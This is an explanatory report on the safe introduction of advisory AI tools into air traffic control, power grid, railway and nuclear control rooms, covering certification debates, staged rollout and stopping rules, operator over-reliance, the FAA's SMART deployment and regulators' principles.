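In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, argues that AI in aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance must meet the same standards as any other system. It considers AI unsuitable if it is a "black box", meaning that nobody can understand or trace how it reaches its output. It also warns that an AI system may give made-up answers outside its operating domain without alerting the user. It says rules should not grant AI even limited authority in safety-critical work.

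Air traffic controllers also worry about who takes the blame. The policy of their international federation, IFATCA, is that automated tools must leave controllers in full control of the task, and that a controller should not be liable for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's resolution advisory. The SafeTeam review found that liability currently falls on the controller, and that nobody has clearly divided responsibility among the developer, the service provider and the controller.

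In the same article, the training company CAE describes EASA's proposal as a set of high-level, technology-neutral requirements meant to support the adoption of AI across aviation. Applicants would assess both traditional failures and hazards specific to AI, and would continue to do so in service. This approach appeals to manufacturers because they can show that a system is safe without having to explain every calculation inside it.

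EASA's position lies between these. It keeps the existing principles of proportionality, human oversight and development assurance, but holds that conventional methods need to be extended because they do not cover learning. As safeguards, it limits the criticality of the first systems and, as Halldale reports, does not allow certified systems to keep learning in operation.

Part of the disagreement is about whether "the same standards" means the same level of safety or the same methods. Everyone agrees that AI should meet the same level of safety, and EASA explicitly rules out lowering safety expectations for it. But a neural network cannot comply with the same methods, because its individual weights do not correspond to requirements. If those methods were required, the ECA's demand for traceable decisions would exclude most learned systems, however well they performed in tests.

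The case for extending the existing methods is strongest where conventional software limits what the learned part can do. In the example, developers can verify the checker in the usual way and reserve the new methods for the path predictor. They still need to trust the predictor, because the checker relies on its output, but that trust now depends on one measurable error. The ECA's objection is much harder to answer when a network chooses the manoeuvre with no separate check, and EASA's refusal to accept SWAL 1 and 2 suggests that the regulator is not yet satisfied either.

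Lanzi and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to conventional advisers too. Established safety assessment grew out of methods for physical parts that break. Its fault trees suit component failures but model human performance poorly, because one human event changes the chance of the next. For example, a controller who has just seen the tool make a mistake is more likely to check its next advisory, and a fault tree that multiplies fixed probabilities does not account for this. A rule-based adviser with fully traceable code would therefore need the same trial with controllers as one that uses a neural network.

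## Introducing the tool into service and monitoring it

The safety case for the example adviser assumes that controllers will still look for conflicts after six months with the tool. The centre can check assumptions like this only in service, not in a week-long trial. It should therefore begin with little traffic depending on the tool and add more as the evidence grows.

### From shadow mode to full use

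| Stage | Traffic and controllers | What the centre learns | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, about four months | All the sector's traffic; controllers do not see the advice | Whether the tool works on live data as it did in simulation | At most 12 unsafe advisories in 20,000 |
| Limited use, three months | At most 10 aircraft; eight controllers, each with a colleague who watches the same traffic without the tool | Whether the display, the procedures and the red banner work | The banner appears in every data failure, and controllers find conflicts themselves as often as before |
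| Wider use, six months | At most 14 aircraft, then 18; more controllers | Whether this still holds in busy traffic | Controllers still reject planted errors in the simulator as often as the safety case assumes |
| Other sectors | New routes and procedures | Whether the evidence from the first sector applies | Each sector passes its own period in shadow mode |

At 10 advisories an hour, a sector open 16 hours a day produces 160 a day, so 20,000 take 125 days. During that time, engineers can check the path predictor directly by comparing its predictions with the radar positions of aircraft that receive no new clearance for eight minutes. They can't check the advice this way because the controller has resolved the conflict by other means, so they have to simulate what would have happened if the aircraft had followed the advisory, and any simulator error affects the result. Shadow mode also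 provides no evidence about over-reliance, since controllers never see the output.

Limited use in quiet traffic provides less of this evidence than it seems to. Suppose the quiet sector produces 4 advisories an hour, of which 0.5 in 1,000 are unsafe, the rate assumed earlier for easier traffic. The eight controllers would receive 5,760 advisories between them in 90 days, about three of them unsafe. That is too few to show whether controllers catch errors, and after three months of nearly perfect advice, they may already trust the tool when they start using it in harder traffic. This stage is mainly useful for finding practical faults, such as an advisory that covers another aircraft's label.

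The centre should change one thing at a time. If it raises the traffic limit, brings in new controllers and installs new software in the same week, nobody will know which change caused a problem.

### When to stop

The centre should write its stopping rules before each stage begins, because managers who have already announced a tool and paid for it will find it easy to explain away a month of poor results.

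Some events should stop the tool at once, such as a loss of separation after a controller followed an advisory, or advice that stays on the screen when the radar data are too old. Other stopping rules should depend on a count of events. The centre might stop the example adviser if 10 or more advisories in a block of 5,000, about a month's traffic, are unsafe. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the maximum allowed in the safety case, the expected number is 5, and chance alone would produce 10 or more in about 3 per cent of blocks. If the rate has tripled, the rule will stop the tool in 93 per cent of blocks. A limit of 6 would detect smaller increases, but it would also stop an acceptable tool in 38 per cent of blocks.

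The person who applies the rules should have no stake in the tool's success, and any controller should be able to switch the tool off at their own position. Switching it off also has to remain practical. If the centre has raised the sector's traffic limit or cut its staff because of the tool, managers will hesitate to switch it off because doing so would delay flights. This is another reason for the tool's definition to prohibit both changes.

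### Training

Controllers need to learn the tool's operating domain, its prohibited uses and how to check an advisory against the radar picture. They also need practice with several kinds of wrong advice. The exercises should include a conflict the tool misses and a complete tool failure in busy traffic.

A 20-hour course with 200 advisories might include 10 unsafe ones, 50 times the rate expected in service, to give controllers enough practice with them. Instructors should explain that the rate is deliberately high, or controllers may conclude that the tool is bad and ignore it.

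The score on the ten errors is useful for identifying who needs more practice, but it is weak evidence for the safety case. Even if a controller catches nine, the 95 per cent upper bound on their rate of accepting errors is 39 per cent. People on a course also expect errors, so they look harder than they would at work.

Supervisors and technicians need training too. In the example, the supervisor has to switch the tool off for thunderstorms. Technicians who maintain the tool's data links should know which of its functions each job will interrupt and whom to tell, so that no controller loses a function without knowing it, as one did at Überlingen.

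### What to log

| Record | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|
| The tool's inputs, their age and the software version | Engineers can repeat the calculation. |
| The advisory, the reason displayed and the time on screen | Reviewers see what the controller saw. |
| The controller's response and the clearance given by radio | A controller may reject an advisory on the screen and then give the same clearance. |
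| The paths that the aircraft flew, and the simulated result without later corrections | A late correction can hide an unsafe clearance. |
| Conflicts for which the tool gave no advisory | The other records contain no trace of them. |

The log can eventually show what share of unsafe advisories controllers accept in service, which the trial could only estimate. One sector produces 58,400 advisories a year, of which about 58 will be unsafe if the rate is one in 1,000. If controllers accept 30 per cent of those, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the acceptance rate after a year runs from about 18 to 42 per cent. This is still wide, but it is based on real advice in real traffic. To identify the unsafe advisories in the first place, reviewers can rerun every advisory automatically with the winds and climb rates that actually occurred, then examine by hand those that would have brought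 aircraft too close.

Controllers may resist the log, or click whatever looks best, if they think managers will use it to discipline them. The centre should agree in advance with the controllers' union on who can read an individual's records.

### Drift in the data and in reliance

Traffic changes after the tool enters service. Airlines buy new aircraft, neighbouring centres move routes, and winds differ from those in the training data. These changes, known as data drift, show up in prediction errors within minutes, long before they lead to an unsafe advisory.

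An average over all traffic can hide large errors for one group of aircraft. Suppose the mean error after eight minutes is normally 0.6 NM, and engineers investigate if it exceeds 0.75 NM. A new type of jet makes up 5 per cent of the traffic, and the tool's errors for it are three times as large, or 1.8 NM. The overall mean rises only to 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.66 NM, which is below the threshold for investigation. Engineers should therefore track errors separately by aircraft type, phase of flight and route.

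Controllers' reliance on the tool can change over time even if the software does not. Response times are one sign of this. If checking an advisory takes 15 seconds and the typical response time falls to 4 seconds, controllers are probably not checking most of the advice, although they may have become quicker at checking. To find out which, the centre needs to plant errors in the advice and see whether controllers catch them, which it cannot do with live traffic.

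Regular simulator sessions can test whether controllers still reject the tool's errors. Suppose that a year after the introduction, each of 100 controllers meets one unannounced error during a session, and 40 accept it. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on acceptance is about 32 per cent, so acceptance now exceeds the safety case's limit of 30 per cent. If response times have fallen but controllers reject as many planted errors as before, they have probably become more skilled. The centre should also track how many conflicts controllers find when the tool misses them, because measuring their responses to advice will not detect a decline in their own search.

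To detect under-reliance, reviewers can look for cases where controllers rejected a correct advisory and then took a worse action. An increase in such cases after a well-known failure would suggest that controllers have lost more trust in the tool than is warranted.

### Updating the model

A retrained model is a new tool for the safety case, even if the screen looks the same. The centre should keep the version in use fixed, run the new version alongside it in shadow mode, and examine the cases where they differ. If 2 per cent of 20,000 advisories differ, reviewers have 400 to judge. They also need to test the new version on encounters the developers have not used.

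An update that reduces the tool's errors can still make the controller and tool together less safe. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 advisories from the old version are unsafe, all of them involving slow climbs. Controllers have learned to check slow-climb advisories and accept only one of the 10 unsafe ones. The new version gives only 6 unsafe advisories in 10,000, but they involve turns, which controllers have learned to trust. If controllers accept 60 per cent of them, they relay 3.6 unsafe advisories per 10,000, more than three times as many as before. An update that changes the type of error, the display or the timing of the advice therefore needs another trial with controllers. For a smaller change, a briefing and a few weeks of limited use may be enough.

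The centre should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall. If a fault is urgent and the correction needs testing, switching the tool off in the meantime is usually safest.

### Keeping manual skill

Controllers could work one shift in ten without the tool, in traffic busy enough to require real planning. In the earlier example, a controller issues 0.01 unsafe clearances an hour without the tool and 0.008 with it, so working a tenth of the time without it would raise the average to 0.0082. If controllers instead lost enough skill to double their unaided error rate, they would issue 0.013 an hour even with the tool, because it would prevent half of the 0.02 and add 0.003.

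Nobody knows whether one shift in ten is enough to preserve the skill. The centre can find out by testing controllers in the simulator every six months, with the tool set to fail when 18 aircraft are in the sector, and comparing the results with those from before the tool was introduced. If the results get worse, controllers need more practice.

### What SMART does

The FAA's SMART tool plans traffic flows and schedules but does not separate aircraft. Its introduction is therefore a test of how an aviation authority brings an AI tool into service, but it provides little evidence about tools that advise controllers on conflicts between aircraft.

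SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. It then recommends changes to schedules and routes. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) describes how officials at the FAA's command centre in Virginia pass these recommendations to towers and other facilities, where controllers can follow or ignore them. In its fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA calls the tool a "planning layer" and leaves controllers responsible for separation. The fact sheet also mentions "potential conflicts", which appears to mean flights competing for the same airspace or runway, not pairs of aircraft about to come too close.

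A bad recommendation would usually cause delays. It could also affect safety indirectly, for example by sending more traffic into a sector than its controllers can handle. FAA staff normally have hours to notice such a mistake, much more time than a controller gets to check a turn.

### From contract to nationwide use

Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that in mid-June 2026 an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, while key functions still needed defining. The FAA announced its contract with the company Air Space Intelligence on 22 June in its *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years.

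The FAA first used the tool 91 days later, on 21 September, in what *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (General Aviation News, 2026) calls a "limited mode" around Washington. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the plan was to begin by rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather and to expand gradually to other tasks and regions. It is unclear whether the altitude limit still applied.

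The FAA started in Washington, one of the country's busiest and most complex areas, rather than in a quiet sector. This choice is easier to defend for a planning tool, which has little to plan where there is no congestion. Each recommendation also carries lower stakes, which fits the FAA's stated preference for starting with low-risk uses of AI.

Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation, ending on 20 December if counted from the launch, would precede nationwide use. But on 10 November, day 50, the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). At the launch, *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (Willis, 2026) had given 2028 as the target for nationwide deployment. The FAA may have kept the tool's functions limited while widening the area, or may regard the wider use as part of the evaluation.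 Public accounts do not mention an intermediate stage between Washington and the whole country.

The only results reported so far concern efficiency. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) quotes an FAA statement that staff had rerouted 180 flights with SMART's help by 10 November, or 3.6 a day. On average, each flight saved 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. The statement as quoted does not include how many recommendations staff rejected or whether the reroutes delayed other flights. Even if none of the 180 reroutes had caused a problem, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of reroutes that cause problems would be 1.7 per cent.

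### The lawmakers' questions and the replies

On 9 October, a group of more than two dozen mostly Democratic lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. Their letter cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation bias, and its questions match many of the steps above:

- Did the FAA complete and sign a safety risk assessment, and did it waive or shorten any reviews to meet the launch date?
- How did it validate the AI models, and how do they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
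- What training did staff receive before the launch?
- How much weight should staff give to a recommendation, and can they override one that their facility's managers have already accepted?
- Does the FAA record which recommendations staff accept or override?
- What data will the 90-day evaluation collect, who will conduct it, and which measures will decide whether it has succeeded?

The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA classed SMART as high-impact AI under the White House memorandum. They set a deadline of 19 October.

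The FAA's public replies have mostly been about who makes the decisions. Its officials told General Aviation News that staff review every recommendation and that managers at local facilities can decline it. Shepardson reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and emphasised that controllers remain in charge. The replies don't establish how accurate the recommendations are or how often staff catch a bad one. A safety case that relies on human authority instead of a trial lacks the same information.

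In the contract announcement, Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the software "commercially proven technology" that major airlines already use. This may explain how the FAA could begin so soon after signing the contract. But an airline plans its own flights, whereas the FAA has to balance the demands of all airlines and the workload of its controllers, so the software's success with airlines is only partial evidence that it will work for the FAA.

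The controllers' union supported SMART months before anyone used it in operations. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said in April, as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. He added that controllers had lacked a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins. Daniels was supporting the idea and could not yet judge its introduction.

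Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, was more critical. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), issued on launch day, he reported hearing that the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them before the launch. If only planners at the command centre use the software, controllers may need little training, but the local managers who accept or decline its recommendations still need some. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer nevertheless co-led the letter asking for a pause. In a statement quoted by Wilkinson (2026) in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he still wanted feedback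 from controllers and independently verified testing.

On 24 November, two weeks after the nationwide expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote again. According to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system. They asked what data it had used and what would keep air traffic control working if SMART failed. They also cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had raised safety concerns. They wanted answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to them directly.

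The letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours on 13 November, three days after the expansion. Ryan reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor to the telecommunications failure that caused the stop, because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is not evidence against that explanation.

### Which steps the public record documents

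| Step | Public record for SMART, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of the task | Partly documented. The FAA describes the function and rules out replacing controllers or taking control of aircraft, but gives no full operating domain. |
| Shadow mode | Not documented. The "limited mode" at launch was already operational use. |
| Limited use | Documented, around Washington from 21 September. |
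| Decision to expand | The date is public, but the criteria and evidence behind it are not. |
| Stopping rules | None published. |
| Training | No programme published. Beyer heard that controllers had received none before the launch. |
| Logging | The FAA counts reroutes, but has published no record of recommendations, responses and outcomes. |
| Monitoring for drift, and updates | No plan published. |
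| Working without the tool | Facilities can decline recommendations. No plan for an outage is public. |

Most of these gaps are in what the FAA has published, and it may have done work that it has not made public. Changes to the American air traffic system have to go through safety risk management, so a signed assessment may well exist. The FAA may also have answered the lawmakers privately. No formal answer or evaluation plan appears to be public, and the evaluation period has not yet ended.

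An audit could show which of the two possibilities is correct. Wilkinson reports that on 13 October most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk management for SMART and the measures it uses to evaluate the tool. It is unclear whether the office has agreed.

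## Advisory AI in power grids, railways and nuclear plants

Operators in other control rooms often have more time to check advice than air traffic controllers do, but less than the FAA planners who use SMART. If an action can be undone, the operator can correct an error noticed after acting. A computer that can simulate an action beforehand can block some bad suggestions even when the operator has no time to check them.

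| Domain | Time to act | Can the action be undone? | Can a computer simulate it first? | Last automatic defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Minutes | Only while the aircraft are far enough apart | Yes, but wind and climb rates are uncertain | Collision-avoidance commands |
| Power grid | Minutes after a failure, hours when planning | Switching usually can; a blackout may take hours to repair | Yes, in seconds | Equipment that disconnects overloaded lines |
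| Railway | Minutes, and trains can wait | Often, but a train on the wrong route may have to reverse | Yes, but repair times are uncertain | Interlocking and automatic brakes |
| Nuclear plant | Minutes to hours | Some actions cannot, such as releasing coolant | Only if the operators know the plant's condition | Automatic reactor shutdown |

### Keeping a power grid within its limits

A transmission line heats up as it carries more current. If it carries too much for too long, it sags towards the ground and protective equipment disconnects it. Its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, so one failure can grow into a blackout. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it could lose any single line and keep the others within their limits. After a failure, they have to restore that margin.

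Suppose a power station at A supplies towns B and C, which use 100 megawatts (MW) each. Two identical lines run from A to B, one from A to C and one from B to C, and each can carry 120 MW. One of the A–B lines fails. The simplest power-flow calculation uses the formula

flow on a line = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends and x is its reactance, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. Power therefore divides between two paths in inverse proportion to their reactance. Let x be 1 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 2 for A–C. Town B's supply can take the direct path, with a reactance of 1, or the path through C, with a reactance of 3, so 75 MW goes directly and 25 MW through C. Town C's supply has two paths with a reactance of 2, so 50 MW takes each. The A–B line carries 75 + 50 = 125 MW, which is 5 MW too much.

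| Action | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 MW | 75 MW | 25 MW |
| Disconnect B–C | 100 MW | 100 MW | 0 |
| Disconnect A–C | 200 MW | 0 | 100 MW |
| Start a 20 MW generator in C | 115 MW | 65 MW | 15 MW |

Disconnecting B–C works because C's supply no longer passes through B. Switching off the line costs almost nothing, whereas the generator burns fuel, but an operator may not think of relieving an overload by switching off a healthy line. Operators can also rearrange the connections inside a substation, where each line joins one of two conductors called busbars. A substation with eight connections has up to 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, and ten such substations have more than 10²¹ combined arrangements. An assistant is meant to search these options and suggest a few good ones.

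### From competitions to an assistant

Researchers developed many of the search methods for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, in which programs controlled a simulated grid for several days in five-minute steps, using only switching actions. The score rewarded spare capacity on the lines. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the grid had 20 lines and that the winning program was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

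The 2020 round of the power network challenge attracted more than 300 participants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Kelly, 2021) describes the round's simulator, Grid2Op, which added unpredictable renewable energy and sudden line disconnections. One later winner used a neural network to shortlist actions and an optimisation program to choose among them. This method suits an advisory tool because the operator, rather than the optimisation program, could choose from the shortlist.

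More recent programs search several moves ahead, but researchers still test many of them on small grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) uses a grid of 14 substations and 1,004 scenarios, each lasting 28 days (8,064 steps), and reserves a tenth of the scenarios for testing. If a program survived all of these roughly 100 test scenarios, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 3 per cent per scenario, or about one failure every two and a half years on this one small grid.

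*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts a program built for full automation to advise human operators. One component monitors the grid for overloads and failed lines, the program proposes switching actions, and the operator evaluates them and confirms one. The program produces suggestions in less than three seconds, which leaves operators nearly all the available time to check them. Speed alone does not show that they will use the time that way.

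### AI4REALNET and the GridOptions trial

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) reported that there was no standard way to test such assistants, and recommended checking for over-reliance and loss of skill as well as measuring performance. The European project AI4REALNET has since tried to create a common testing method for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, according to its own presentation (AI4REALNET, 2026).

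CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a progress report up to September 2025, describes a test method with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Programs called perturbation agents simulate failures and cyberattacks, and testers measure how well the AI recovers. One agent that learned by imitation outperformed others trained by deep reinforcement learning, though the report gives no figures. It lists protocols for assessing workload, trust and user experience, but gives no results from trials with operators. It does not mention measuring how often operators accept a wrong recommendation.

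*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with AI4REALNET funding, did involve operators. It tested GridOptions, which is already in a control room at TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. The tool looks for overloads in the next 24 hours and shows several switching strategies with the effects of each. A control-room operator chooses one and arranges the switching.

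All eight senior operators who use the tool worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the last tasks, and two needed help more often. Three then did more open-ended tasks while the researchers recorded them.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first part, and a workload of zero suggests the session was nothing like a busy shift. More importantly, Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the trial. The trial therefore could not test their expectation that a choice of strategies would reduce over-reliance.

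Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing and see the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. A complacent operator who had stopped checking would skip it too. Planting an error in the switching actions would distinguish complacent operators from those who knew the answer. However, TenneT could not repeat the trial proposed for the example conflict adviser, because that trial needs nine first failures and each of the eight users can provide only one.

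### Checking suggestions by power-flow calculation

A separate program can apply each suggestion to a copy of the current grid and calculate the flows. In the example, it would calculate that disconnecting A–C puts 200 MW on A–B, and block the suggestion before the operator saw it. This check works regardless of how the assistant produced the suggestion. It should use the full alternating-current calculation, since the simple formula leaves out voltage limits and energy losses.

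The program should also repeat the calculation for each line that could fail next. Disconnecting B–C passes the first check but fails this one, because town B would lose its supply if A–B failed. Reconnecting B–C would then put 200 MW on A–C. The operator may still choose to disconnect B–C for a short time while starting 80 MW of generation in the towns, which would reduce that flow to the 120 MW limit. The operator has to use the calculated flows to decide which risk to take and for how long.

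The check has several blind spots:

- **Wrong data.** If town B's demand rises to 125 MW, A–B is overloaded even with B–C disconnected. If the database shows a switch as closed when it is open, the calculation describes a different grid. The assistant normally uses the same data, so it will make the same mistake.
- **The switching itself.** A power-flow calculation gives the flows after the grid has settled. It does not show whether the voltage will swing dangerously on the way, whether the switch will work or whether a repair crew is on the line.
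- **Missing suggestions.** The check can reject a bad option but cannot supply a better one that the assistant overlooked.

Checking the AI's suggestions can also change how operators behave. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 suggestions are unsafe and operators accept 30 per cent of those, or three. A check that stops nine of the ten leaves one. If operators trust anything marked "checked" and accept 90 per cent of the unsafe suggestions that remain, they accept 0.9 on average. The grid is safer, but the operators now provide almost no protection against errors that the check cannot detect. A trial should therefore plant errors that pass the check.

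### Railway rescheduling and interlocking

When a train breaks down or a line closes, dispatchers decide which trains should wait, take another route or be cancelled. Suppose a freight train reaches one end of a single-track section at 10:00 and needs 12 minutes to cross it, while a passenger train reaches the other end at 10:04 and needs 6 minutes. If the freight train goes first, the passenger train waits 8 minutes. If the passenger train goes first, the freight train waits 10 minutes. An AI adviser that minimises passengers' delay would hold the freight train, although this adds 2 minutes to the total delay to trains.

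On a railway, a wrong suggestion from an advisory AI is unlikely to cause a collision because the interlocking locks signals and points (the movable rails at junctions) so that a signaller cannot set conflicting routes. If a signaller follows advice to send two trains into the same section, the second train's signal stays red.

Interlocking is a stronger check than a power-flow calculation or a conflict adviser's predicted path because it relies mainly on track sensors that detect where trains are now, rather than on a forecast. Air traffic control has no equivalent, since an aircraft cannot stop and wait at a red signal. Engineers can assure the interlocking to the highest standard and treat the rescheduling adviser mostly as a planning tool.

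The adviser can still cause harm, for example by recommending that two 700-metre freight trains be sent towards each other on a line where the only passing place is 600 metres long. The interlocking keeps the trains apart, but they cannot pass each other, so one has to reverse while other trains queue behind it. Passengers may be stuck in a tunnel or on a crowded platform. Simulating the upcoming timetable should reveal such a deadlock if the train lengths in the data are correct.

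Interlocking also has a gap, because signallers can authorise a driver to pass a red signal when equipment fails. In February 2016, a signaller near Bad Aibling in Germany wrongly used a special signal to give this authorisation, and two passenger trains collided head-on, killing 12 people. No AI was involved. A safety case that relies on interlocking therefore has to either exclude AI advice given while signallers are bypassing it or provide separate evidence for those periods.

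AI4REALNET tests its railway programs in a simulator called FLATLAND. The project's progress report describes reinforcement learning agents for railways but no trial with dispatchers, so it cannot show how often dispatchers would catch a bad plan.

### Diagnosis and procedures in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor automatically when a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit. Operators still have to work out what has gone wrong and choose the right written procedure, because the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators did not realise that a valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. They thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Simulating that reduction would have helped them only if the simulation had included the open valve.

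*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes an assistant that helps operators diagnose the plant's state. It displays the most likely diagnosis and the number of the matching procedure. The operator can also open a list of other possible diagnoses, with a confidence level for each, and see the measurements on which the diagnosis is based. The assistant also shows whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the procedure, which instruments may be faulty and how long remains before automatic shutdown.

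Fixed rules could compare the plant's measurements with a procedure's starting conditions independently of the neural network. This would catch a diagnosis that does not fit the measurements, but a faulty instrument could cause errors in both the rule check and the network. Cho and Lee warn that AI diagnosis can be unpredictable in situations outside its training data, and that a model trained on a simulator may do worse in a real plant. Their work covers only the design, so it does not show whether operators would open the list of alternative diagnoses or stop at the first one.

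Older experiments show that diagnostic aids can help. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a 1991 test at Halden, Norway, of a rule-based expert system in a full-scope reactor simulator. Operators with the system made better diagnoses but considered a narrower range of causes than those without it. A narrow search saves time when the aid is right but makes the real fault harder to find when it is wrong. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee, 1994) reports that operators with an aid did better on multiple faults and on faults they had not practised. Neither result shows how often operators follow a wrong diagnosis.

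The most realistic evidence comes from the experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning, in which licensed crews used a computerised procedure system with different degrees of automation. They found none of the expected harm from more automation, and the crews' awareness of the situation even improved as automation increased. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, points out that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. The experiment therefore tested whether an aid helps with a plant fault, not what happens when the aid is wrong.

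They also object that the awareness test covered which measurements were important, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. These objections are convincing enough to leave the question open, but do not show that the harm exists in real control rooms.

The small number of crews tested is another obstacle. The experiment had eight crews in each condition, and Idaho National Laboratory tested a fault-detection aid in two studies with three licensed crews. Even if every crew had received one wrong instruction and rejected it, neither group would have been large enough to show that crews accept wrong instructions less than 30 per cent of the time.

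Students could make larger trials possible. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at a test facility of the US regulator, concludes that students can stand in for operators when researchers look for workload problems. It leaves automation to future research. Students are doubtful substitutes in a test of wrong diagnoses, because they may lack the knowledge to recognise one.

There is even less evidence on language models. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers and concluded that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect operators' trust in these models.

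### What the nuclear regulators expect

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which is not formal guidance. The paper sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy they have. Where failure could seriously affect safety, a central question is whether people can verify the output in a reasonable time before acting on it.

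This differs from EASA's levels, which depend on formal authority. A diagnostic adviser might pass the test when operators have an hour and fail it when they have two minutes, although the operators make the decision in both cases. The regulators also warn of complacency among operators.

They favour using the simplest suitable technology and limiting the AI's possible outputs with conventional systems, partly because they believe no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also doubt that testing alone can provide much assurance for such complex systems. A developer whose only evidence was the example conflict adviser's 12 failures in 20,000 trials would probably still have to show them what prevents harm when the AI fails.

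Later British work makes the point about advisers more explicit. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a research report for ONR, generally rates advisory systems as low-risk, but high-risk if they could mislead operators about critical decisions. It gives special attention to outputs that are "plausible but wrong" and rejects the assumption that an operator will intervene. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) concluded that the existing British framework, which sets safety goals and leaves the methods to the operating company, is suitable for AI. That project examined two computer-vision applications but no control-room adviser, and ONR does not treat its findings as a formal position.

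The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reached a similar conclusion in October 2024, when it finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. In November 2026, the NRC still described this review as the basis for future work, on a page that calls AI "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order of 29 September. Among these documents, the joint principles remain the relevant statement for Canada.

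An international exercise supports the preference for independent checks. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that regulators, plant operators and technologists examined a hypothetical AI system for detecting anomalies in live plant data. For high-stakes uses, they considered explanations insufficient and suggested comparing the AI's output with fixed rules or a physical model.

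### Which aviation findings apply elsewhere

The easiest finding to reproduce has been that a good aid improves performance. The Halden experiment and the study by Sassen and colleagues both found better diagnosis with an aid, and controllers similarly performed better with a reliable conflict tool. Participants in the Halden experiment also searched more narrowly with the aid. This is consistent with the concern that people look less widely once a tool has given them an answer, though the reported result does not show that narrower searching caused errors.

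The finding that operators lose awareness as automation increases has been shown less clearly here. Jamieson and Skraaning found that awareness rose with more automation, but the dispute about their measure is unresolved.

Evidence for automation bias in grids, railways and nuclear plants still comes largely from aviation, medicine and laboratory tasks. The bias is reasonable to expect because operators in these control rooms divide their attention between tasks. But its size there is an assumption, as are the loss of manual skill and the greater acceptance of advice that resembles an operator's own solution. The GridOptions trial measured none of these three effects.

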